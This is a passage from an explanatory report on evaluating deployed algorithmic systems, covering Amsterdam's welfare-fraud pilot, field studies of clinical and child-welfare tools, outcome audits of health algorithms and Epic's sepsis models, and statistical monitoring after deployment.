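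Some of the reversal may be chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants. A 22% difference would then mean it wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men. That is a gap of 16 people, and chance alone would often produce a gap of 12. The same 22% difference would be stronger evidence of a real reversal if the model had wrongly flagged a larger share of applicants. Either way, the nearly equal results before the pilot did not show that the model would be fair to new applicants.

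The accounts differ on how people worked alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed the same applications. The city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes an employee checking each flag before a full investigation. Such a check protects applicants, but the city cannot learn from it whom a caseworker would have flagged without the model.

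Privacy law kept Lighthouse Reports from seeing individual records, so it sent its tests to the city, which ran them and returned the totals. The city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. Lighthouse Reports found no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, and the numbers largely agreed with the city's internal reports.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very difficult for him to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate, but he and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping meant returning to caseworkers whose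 decisions were also biased.

Critics thought the problems had started earlier. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, had warned that equal results for migrants overall could hide unfairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. He also objected to judging people by data about others' past behaviour, which no correction would change. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council was not surprised by the result, and said the council had always maintained that caseworkers were biased too.

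The pilot gave the city no good reason to replace one biased process with another that investigated more people, though Berkers is right that stopping the model did not make the process fair. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim that it treats groups more equally and selects cases better than staff do. A reader relying on the entry would learn the results from before the pilot but not the results that led the city to end it.

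### Harm during a pilot

Everyone wrongly flagged in the Amsterdam pilot was a real applicant who might face questions or a delayed payment. Some critics conclude that governments should not run such pilots at all. Amnesty International wants a ban on government algorithms that profile people by risk, and wants agencies to stop using them before a ban takes effect (van Trigt, 2026).

In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts argues that discrimination can only really be established once it has occurred. If so, nobody can guarantee in advance that a pilot will be harmless. A trial in which nobody acts on the model's output can still catch some discrimination first, as Amsterdam's did with the original model. The city could have repeated that trial with the corrected model, leaving caseworkers to screen the applications arriving in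 2023 while experts privately checked the model's flags. The Toronto team repeated its trial after repairing its kidney model. In Amsterdam, a second trial would probably have revealed the excess flags before they affected anybody, though not how staff would respond to them.

When a live pilot goes ahead, the people running it can limit the harm. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends writing down procedures for returning to the previous version, and suspending a system when its performance goes outside limits set beforehand. For a welfare model, one limit could be the number of people wrongly flagged in each group, and a named official could be required to stop the pilot when it is reached. Amsterdam planned to have one employee check each flag, a second investigate and a third make the final decision, and to train staff not to trust the model too readily. Keeping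 a random share of applications under the old process would also have allowed a fair comparison.

A city can also choose a use in which mistakes do less damage. De Zwart suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. It would still select some people wrongly, but they would receive an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

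## Fieldwork where systems are used

In fieldwork, researchers go to the clinic, office or home where people use a system and watch what they do with it. Chancellor called for this kind of study, which can reveal workarounds that rarely show up in a system's own records. A live pilot, by contrast, usually ends after some months, and the people running it mostly record what they planned to measure.

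### How researchers do it

Most field studies combine observation with interviews. In the lending example, a researcher might sit beside a loan officer for a morning and note when the officer looks at each score, which other records they open, and whom they phone. In a contextual inquiry, the researcher also asks questions during the work, such as why the officer has just ignored a score. An officer asked the same question a month later may just describe the official procedure.

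Diary studies suit homes and events that are too rare or private for a researcher to watch. Participants write a short entry whenever the system does something odd or they find a way around it, and the researcher later asks them about the entries. Repeat visits help the researcher see whether habits change once the system is no longer new.

Researchers choose sites partly for contrast and partly for access. *Organising new technologies*, a researcher's account of their own projects, describes two hospitals that used the same algorithm to detect acute kidney injury. One sent its alerts straight to the wards, while the other sent them to specialist nurses who could spot diagnostic errors. Using the same algorithm makes it easier to see differences in how the hospitals organised the work, although any two hospitals also differ in other ways.

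In the field, researchers write notes and record interviews. *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, Duke University's trial registry entry for a study of a sepsis warning system in North Carolina, lists field notes, recordings, transcripts and survey responses. It names lost working time and loss of anonymity as the two risks to the staff interviewed.

To turn notes into findings, researchers label each passage with a short description, such as "overrules score" or "waits for screen". They group the labels into themes, then search the notes for cases that contradict those themes. A theme is more convincing if it appears in both the observations and the interviews, and at several sites. Fieldwork of this kind can establish how something happens, but seldom how often it happens. A researcher who sees three of eight loan officers ignore the scores cannot conclude that 38% of all officers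 do.

Experiments are better than fieldwork at measuring how often something happens, but they leave out much of the job. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a study of a child welfare agency, points out that most research on people working with AI takes place in laboratories or on crowdsourcing websites. Participants do not face the time limits, scarce resources and pressure from managers that affect decisions in a real agency.

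### An eye-disease detector in Thai clinics

The best-known field study of a medical AI system predates the current generation of AI. It looked at a Google system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year but had only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take up to ten weeks. Google's system detected the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle return a result within ten minutes.

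In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied the system's use at 11 clinics. They visited regularly over eight months, interviewing nurses and watching them screen patients, while a separate study measured the system's accuracy. They also asked how nurses had worked without the system. Most nurses felt able to recognise the disease but not to judge its severity, and some complained that doctors dismissed their readings. "They don't believe us," one said. Several hoped the system would support their readings.

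The system rejected more than a fifth of the images as unreadable. Its designers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject anything below a certain standard, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing images to get them accepted.

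Slow internet connections added to the delays. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten people in the first two hours.

The system also helped nurses refer patients with a positive result sooner, and one nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede describes how the fieldwork led the researchers to change the rules during the study, so that a specialist reviewed each rejected image alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel.

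Laboratory accuracy had not revealed the refusals because testers calculated it only on images good enough to read. An earlier study of Thai patients, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), analysed 25,326 "gradable" images. If a system refuses 21 of every 100 images and reads 95% of the others correctly, its reported accuracy is 95%, but only about 75 of the 100 images receive a correct result. A stricter standard for image quality could raise the reported accuracy while reducing the number of images that receive a correct result.

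*AI in the "Real World"* (2020) argues that the developers would have avoided these problems if they had studied the clinics' work before deployment. This criticism is partly fair, since someone with a camera and a stopwatch could have found the poor lighting and slow uploads in a day. A silent trial could have counted the refusals too, though not the missed work or the nurses' frustration. But Beede and colleagues did this research to help Google learn about such problems before using the system widely, and it did.

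### What later eye screening found

A system that screens for diabetic eye disease largely kept its laboratory accuracy when used in clinics. Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who reviewed its results, and had about the same false alarm rate.

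Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked Google's system after it had screened more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu. In a random sample of 4,537 images, every patient with severe disease received a referral. But the system still could not grade 20.9% of the images for retinopathy, while expert graders could not grade 13.1%, so the experts could grade at least 37% of the images the system could not. The system also failed to grade 32.5% of images from people over 60, compared with 14.9% from younger people. Measuring accuracy only on the images it graded would not show this difference.

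*Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* reports that another system, IDx-DR, could not analyse the images of 25.5% of 1,716 patients. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reports that photographs from nine primary care sites in a Philadelphia study were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics.

A developer can reduce refusals by accepting worse images, but this also carries risk. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a tool at an Indian community health centre that accepted 99.5% of images. Human graders found 50 of the 686 eyes unreadable, and 21 of those had cataracts, which an eye doctor would want to see anyway. The tool also detected only 26.5% of cases of diabetic macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. The study does not establish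 that poor images caused those misses, but it suggests that a system with a low refusal rate is not necessarily better.

Tests before release therefore gave a good estimate of how well the system would read a clear photograph, but they did not estimate how many patients would leave without a result or how that would affect them.

### The nurses behind a sepsis warning

Fieldwork in Thailand showed why an accurate system was hard to use, and fieldwork at Duke University's hospital showed how much work went into making a system usable. Sepsis is a deadly complication of infection that is treatable but hard to diagnose early. Duke already had pop-up alerts for it, but staff received so many notifications that they had learned to dismiss them. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes how Duke began developing a replacement, Sepsis Watch, in 2016 and trained it on 50,000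 patient records. The new system scans patients' charts in real time and sends warnings to the hospital's rapid response nurses, who inform the doctors.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied the project as it developed. An early paper (Elish, 2018) drew on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation in the emergency department and a cardiac intensive care unit. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) reported on a two-year study of how Duke introduced the system.

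Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* found that Sepsis Watch disrupted some of the hospital's working arrangements. Nurses now had to tell doctors, based on a computer-generated score, that the doctors' own patients might be developing sepsis. This went against the usual hierarchy, and a doctor who took it badly might ignore the warning. To decide how to deliver it, nurses used their knowledge of the team's schedules, asked how a doctor was doing to judge their mood, and drew on their own clinical expertise.

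Elish and Watkins call this repair work, following Jackson's writing on breakdown. They argue that the hospital could not have made the system work without it, yet such work is often hidden and undervalued. A log of alerts might record that a doctor treated a patient soon after a warning, but not the conversation that persuaded the doctor to act.

The system Elish and Watkins studied included nurses' work as well as software, which matters when another hospital adopts it. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested the model on patients from the emergency departments of another organisation, Summa Health. Such a test can establish whether the predictions are also accurate at a new hospital, but not whether its nurses have the time and standing to deliver them.

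The field studies give weaker evidence on the size of the effect. Duke did not compare wards that ran Sepsis Watch with and without the nurses, so nobody knows how many warnings would have failed without the nurses' repair work. The two kidney-injury hospitals come closer to such a comparison, but the argument drawn from them, that many patients might die before a hospital without expert checks noticed a faulty algorithm, is hypothetical.

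### Call workers and wrong scores

Saxena and colleagues used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to illustrate a mismatch between required and achievable performance. The tool also provides unusually good evidence on how people cope when a system is wrong. Call workers see a score from 1 to 20 for most reports of child maltreatment. If the score for a child's predicted risk of entering foster care is 18 or higher, a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

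The county introduced the tool in August 2016 and later discovered that some database searches had wrongly returned zeros, so for a time the tool calculated certain scores from incorrect information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores workers saw with recalculated, correct scores. Most were the same or close, but in some cases the error changed whether the rule about a supervisor's approval applied.

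De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers' decisions changed markedly after the tool arrived, so they were not ignoring it out of algorithm aversion, in which people stop trusting a tool after seeing it make errors. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if rejecting it required a supervisor's approval, which suggests they also avoided the opposite mistake, automation bias, in which people rely on a tool too much. Workers could look up the family's records themselves, and *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) credits this access with helping them make better decisions.

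This is stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment would give, because the errors were real and unplanned. But some recalculated scores differed because information about a case had changed since the call, so not every mismatch was a fault a worker could have noticed. Workers also may not have spotted any errors. Someone who decides mainly from the call and the records will disagree with wrong scores more often than with right ones, even without suspecting that the tool is broken.

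Decision records cannot distinguish these explanations, but interviews can help. Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving human-AI partnerships in child welfare*, watched call workers and interviewed them about how they used the tool. Workers relied on case details that the model did not have and on their own beliefs about what the model did well or badly. They also felt pressure from the organisation over how they used the tool, and were aware of the mismatch that Saxena and colleagues point out between what it predicts and what a call worker has to decide.

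In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng and colleagues (2022) combined interviews with four years of decisions. They estimated that if the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases it investigated would have been 20%. The gap was 9% with workers making the decisions. Workers said they looked at the whole case and adjusted for the tool's limitations.

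De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not significantly change racial disparities. This finding and that of Cheng and colleagues can both be correct, because the studies made different comparisons. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the tool arrived, while Cheng and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with the tool alone. Suppose the gap was 9% both before and after the county introduced the tool, but the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20%. The workers would then have prevented the tool from widening the gap without narrowing the existing one.

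The studies disagree more seriously about when workers are right to overrule the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the recalculated score as the correct estimate of risk, though they acknowledge that workers have other reasons to depart from it. The workers in Kawakami and colleagues' study doubted even a correctly calculated score, because it predicted something other than what they had to judge. A smaller racial gap is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that workers spared Black families needless investigations, missed children in danger, or some of both. The county learns much less about what happened to children whose cases it did not investigate.

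Together, the studies give good reason not to judge this tool by its model alone, and to worry about changes that look harmless. If the county gave workers less time per call or took away their access to the records, the model's accuracy on past cases would stay the same, but its errors would probably reach more families.

### Language-model assistants

Language-model assistants also depend on people who catch their mistakes. Bloomberg's *Google Taps AI to Revamp Costly Health-Care Push Marred by Flops* (2024) describes Nini Loomis, a nurse with almost two decades of experience, testing a tool that summarised patients' records for the nurse on the next shift. Loomis noticed that the report on one patient left out something that could have been life-threatening. This is a journalist's account of one test, not a field study, but fieldwork could investigate the problem it describes. Loomis knew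 the patient, but the next nurse may not, and could not tell from the report alone that something was missing.

A researcher studying such a tool would need to watch both nurses. The first might correct the summary, rewrite it or approve it unread, and the second might trust it or go back to the chart. Comparing the draft with the final version would show what the first nurse changed, but not whether the nurse had checked the rest.

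Language models make changes between repeat visits harder to interpret. If nurses correct fewer of a model's summaries in June than in January, they may have grown careless, or the supplier may have released a better model. The researcher has to record the version in use at each visit and check a sample of summaries against the charts.

Constant revision is common in other software too. *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems*, by Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala, describes digital products as released half-finished and then improved through cycles of breakdown and repair. It is the editorial introduction to an issue of *Science & Technology Studies* that includes Marja Alastalo and Iiris Lehto's study of a robot for routine data work in Finnish healthcare, which needed human assistance. A single round of fieldwork on a product that keeps changing goes out of date quickly.

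### Who and what fieldwork misses

Few field studies cover many sites. If a fault affects one clinic in ten, a study of 11 clinics chosen at random has a 31% chance of including none of the affected ones. Researchers seldom choose sites at random, and much of what they know about Sepsis Watch comes from one hospital system. Fieldwork is also poor at detecting inequities that develop slowly. A researcher who watches loan officers for a year will not see one group's approvals gradually fall, but may notice the habit that causes the decline.

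Researchers also need permission from the organisation they study. Beede worked for Google, whose system the clinics were using, and Elish wrote *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) with members of the team that developed Sepsis Watch. Such ties give researchers access to meetings and staff that outsiders would not get, and both projects still reported unflattering findings. Organisations that never let researchers in are a greater concern than these ties. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study Allegheny's wrong scores only because the county disclosed the fault, and they describe such disclosure as uncommon. Published field studies may therefore come disproportionately from organisations willing to admit mistakes.

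Staff have their own reasons to keep quiet. In a small team, for example, a manager can easily guess which nurse told a researcher that they had ignored an alert. Repeat visits may build enough trust for staff to admit this, and interviewing them away from the workplace can help.

The people a system has excluded are the hardest to find. The 2022 Thai study left out people whose eyes could not be photographed at all. An observer in a clinic can see a patient leave with a referral to another town, but not whether the patient gets there. Someone who hears that the machine rejects older people's eyes may not come. To reach these people, researchers have to look beyond the clinic, for example by phoning a sample of patients whose images the system refused, or by asking in the surrounding villages who has stopped attending.

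## Outcome records and repeated audits

Fieldwork seldom reveals what happened to people after a system assessed them, but hospitals, insurers and lenders often have this information for hundreds of thousands of people. In an outcome study, researchers link the system's past output for each person to that person's later outcome and compare the results between groups. They can do this without knowing how the system works, but they need an outcome that was recorded equally well for everyone.

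### Equal scores, unequal health

The best-known study of this kind, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), examined an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm calculated a risk score from a year of each patient's insurance claims, without using their race. The large academic hospital in the study automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

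The researchers obtained scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015 and linked them to diagnoses, laboratory results and costs. They compared Black and white patients with the same score. If the score reflected medical need equally well for both groups, these patients should have been about equally ill. At the automatic cut-off, however, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

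The algorithm's makers had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care, as a proxy for need. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and discrimination all reduce the care that Black patients receive. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so a company that checked its predictions against later costs by race would have found almost nothing wrong.

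To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data and looked at the top 3% of patients under each:

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
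| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The study's most quoted figure is a larger increase, from 17.7% to 46.5% if the bias were removed. That figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The simulation assumes perfect knowledge of everyone's health, so the table is a better guide to what a new model could do.

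Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The call workers in Allegheny County seem to have done more to offset their tool's scores.

Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. Together they tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the gap in illness between Black and White patients with the same scores by 84%. In public the company was more defensive. Omar recounts in *Unabashed Bias* that it stressed the algorithm's accuracy for its original purpose and called on hospitals to ensure effective care for underserved patients.

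A developer could have found this bias before selling the algorithm by making the same comparison in past claims and medical records, which already contained both costs and illnesses. Later work has made such a check easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method that identified the biased target using a sample of 1,024 patients, though its developers knew which answer to expect. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs affects the bias in the same case. Visits to specialists, for example, may predict spending much better than they predict illness.

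### A sepsis warning checked from outside

Duke built Sepsis Watch itself, but most hospitals get their models from the company that supplies their electronic records. Epic Systems, the largest such company in the United States, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

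The study used the records of 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. The model produced an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but caught only 843 of the sepsis cases (33%), so about seven out of eight alerts were false. Doctors had failed to give antibiotics in time in only 183 of the cases it caught, so the alerts rarely identified a patient whose treatment was late.

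The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference to how each side defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and counted sepsis as starting when a doctor responded to it, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that definition by detecting signs that a doctor is already worried. The Michigan researchers left out scores that came after a doctor had acted, since a warning has little value by then. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong but predicted something less useful.

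Hospitals could have used the model for years without noticing its failures. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't tell from the alerts how accurate a model is overall. Doctors also have no reason to think about alerts that the model failed to send.

Other hospitals got very different results from the same model. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a combined AUC of 0.65 from three studies covering 922,754 cases. The Michigan result was close to this average, but a hospital could not safely assume that its own result would be too.

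### Testing the same products again

A single audit describes a product at one moment, and the company may change it later. In 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the Gender Shades test of face-analysis programs. The three companies in the original audit had all updated their programs, and the programs' error rates for women with darker skin had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had left out, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

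The contrast suggests that publicly naming companies pushed them to improve, though the companies named were not chosen at random. The re-test also used the same photographs, so the programs could have improved more on those than on faces in general. It measured only the programs' outputs and did not track what happened to people the programs had misjudged.

A recent repeat audit used live patient records. Epic released a second sepsis model in 2022, which uses a different technique and can be adjusted to each hospital's past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems from August 2023 to March 2025. The old model kept running in the background, so they could compare the two on the same patients.

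| | First model | Second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epic's own AUC figures | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| AUC at the four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, at a cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second model did better at every site, and this time the developer's figures were fairly close to its AUC elsewhere. Those figures were less useful for deciding how to run the model. The cut-off needed to catch 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases than it expected. Staff would also have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours.

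The 60% figure excludes some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if a blood count is missing, so Wong and colleagues left out people who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so a cut-off that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of the total. The eye-screening systems similarly looked more accurate when researchers ignored the images the systems had rejected.

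The researchers found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. But they counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so the audit would not show whether doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group.

Audits also don't help customers who keep an old version. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the first model in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second.

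### Routine monitoring

Outside audits are rare, so the organisation using a system has to do most of the checking. In the lending example, a lender could first compare each week's applications with the training data, looking for missing fields, new categories and changes in average income. It could then check the system's outputs, such as the share of applicants refused in each branch and each group. Finally, once borrowers have had time to repay or default, it could compare the outcomes with the system's predictions.

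Input and output checks can start on the first day because they don't require knowing the right answers. They are good at catching broken equipment and software. An input check would have detected the file format change that ruined the Toronto kidney model, and an output check would have detected that the model was flagging every scan.

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose turning these checks into formal statistical tests. A hospital first tests whether its data have changed since release. If they have, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than a preset amount. If so, it identifies the affected patients and collects more labels for them. Each test has a known false alarm rate, which is an improvement on occasional checks by busy clinicians.

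However, the procedure compares the present with the past, so it can miss a system that was unfair from the beginning. The health-cost algorithm would have passed as long as its bias stayed the same. A hospital also needs to compare patient groups, using an outcome that reflects what patients need.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a US government survey in which 79% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after introducing them. Only 58% did so for most or all of their models, and 18% didn't know. 74% checked at least some models for bias, and 57% checked most or all. The hospitals reported on their own practice, and only about half of those invited replied, so the true figures may be lower. A review that Dolin and colleagues cite found that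 manufacturers had a plan for surveillance after release for only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

### Why changed inputs are weak evidence of harm

A lender's model may predict repayment as well as before even after average income rises by 10%, because it has already learned how people with higher incomes behave. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that only some changes in the data worsen a model's predictions.

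Performance can also fall while the inputs look the same. If a large local employer is about to close, this month's applicants may report the same incomes and debts as last month's, yet fewer of them will repay. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulated case in which a model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no input monitor gave a reliable signal. Monitors on the 22 inputs occasionally went off, but they had also done so before anything changed.

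False alarms are hard to avoid with so many inputs. If a lender tests 22 unrelated inputs every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will get at least one in about 68% of weeks. Staff who investigate these alarms and find nothing will probably stop looking, as Duke's doctors did with their pop-ups.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a better warning method based on disagreement between models. Models that fit the old data equally well may give conflicting predictions about unfamiliar cases, which is a sign that the original model's predictions for those cases are unreliable. They tested the method on standard benchmarks and a large set of hospital records, and harmless changes caused few false alarms. But the lender needs to know who repaid to detect the effect of the factory closure, because the new applications look just like the old ones and no method that uses only inputs can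 tell them apart.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A loan can take years to go bad. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that companies commonly wait 120 days or more for the outcomes they need to evaluate a fraud model for card payments. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* tested how delays affect an alarm based on precision. When outcomes arrived immediately, the alarm went off soon after the model began to fail. With a delay of one week, it lagged several steps behind, and with the delays of months to years that are usual in mental health, it never went off during the simulation.

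One remedy is to track an earlier outcome. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* gives the example of a model that predicts 30-day survival, which a hospital could check against five-day survival. A lender could likewise use missed payments in the first three months. The earlier outcome is another proxy, so it needs its own fairness check. For example, borrowers with seasonal income may miss an early payment and still repay in full.

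Companies can also estimate performance from the model's own scores. If applicants with a score of 0.9 have repaid 90% of the time, a lender can average the scores to estimate how many of its current predictions are right. NannyML, a maker of monitoring software, has a method of this kind. The method depends on applicants with a given score repaying at the same rate as before, and an employer's closure would change that rate.

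Some outcomes are never recorded, such as whether refused applicants would have repaid their loans. This problem, known as selective labels, is most damaging where the model scores applicants unfairly low, because the records don't show which refusals were mistakes. However, if borrowers from one district repay more often than other borrowers with the same score, the model is probably scoring that district too low. Obermeyer and colleagues made the same comparison using illness instead of repayment. Lending to a few randomly chosen applicants below the cut-off, as the pre-mortem team suggested, would provide more direct evidence at the cost of some bad loans.

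### Success that looks like failure

Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. Suppose that 50 patients on a ward would deteriorate without treatment, and a model flags 100 patients, including 40 of the 50. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, is 80%, and 40% of its flags are correct. If doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent half of the 40 cases, the records will show 30 patients who deteriorated, of whom the model flagged 20. Its sensitivity will then appear to be 67%, and the share of correct flags 20%, although the model has not changed and its flags helped doctors prevent 20 cases.

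Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, warn that a hospital could abandon a useful model for this reason. In their simulations, when alerts raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the recorded sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the recorded share of correct flags by about 65%.

A hospital could hide the model's output for a random selection of patients and measure accuracy on them. This prevents the output from influencing their care, but withholding it becomes harder to justify as doctors come to rely on the model. The hospital could instead track whether patients do better overall, but an improvement might come from a new drug or a mild winter. Adding treatment as a model input can introduce further error, because sicker patients receive more treatment and the model may therefore associate treatment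 with higher risk.

Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and adding them back. In the example, a hospital that knew the treatment works half the time could recover the 40 correct flags from the 20 in the records. In simulations, the corrected values came close to the true ones. The method works only for yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient, and it requires an unbiased estimate of how well the treatment works, which hospitals often lack.

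The error can also make a model look more accurate than it is, as it might have in Toronto if surgeons had seen the kidney scores. A sepsis alert may prompt tests and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis. Wong and colleagues thought this unlikely to explain their results, since recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new model came into use.

### How long a small difference takes to find

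Even with prompt and complete outcomes, small differences take a long time to detect. Suppose a model misses 10% of the people with a disease in one group and 12% in another. A hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if the groups are really the same. The standard formula gives the number of confirmed cases it needs from each group:

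n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.02² ≈ 3,840

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The middle bracket measures how much the two miss rates vary by chance, and the 0.02 is the difference between the two rates. Because the formula divides by the square of that difference, halving it roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

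Only people who have the disease count toward the sample, since nobody else can be a missed case. If the smaller group supplies 100 confirmed cases a month, the hospital will need more than three years to collect enough. By then the model will have missed about 77 more people in that group than it would have at the lower miss rate. If confirming each diagnosis takes another year, the wait exceeds four years, and the supplier may well have replaced the model by then.

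The hospital can detect larger differences much sooner. It needs only about 200 cases from each group, or two months of data, to tell a miss rate of 10% from one of 20%. If the larger group supplies 900 cases a month and the hospital uses all of them, the wait for the smaller difference falls from 38 months to about 23. Collecting still more data on that group would barely help, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the smaller group.

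### Checking every month and combining hospitals

A hospital will want to check its figures before three years have passed. But if it runs an ordinary test every month for those 38 months, and stops at the first result that is significant at the 5% level, it has about a 30% chance of a false alarm when the groups are the same. Each test is another chance for a random fluctuation to look like a real difference.

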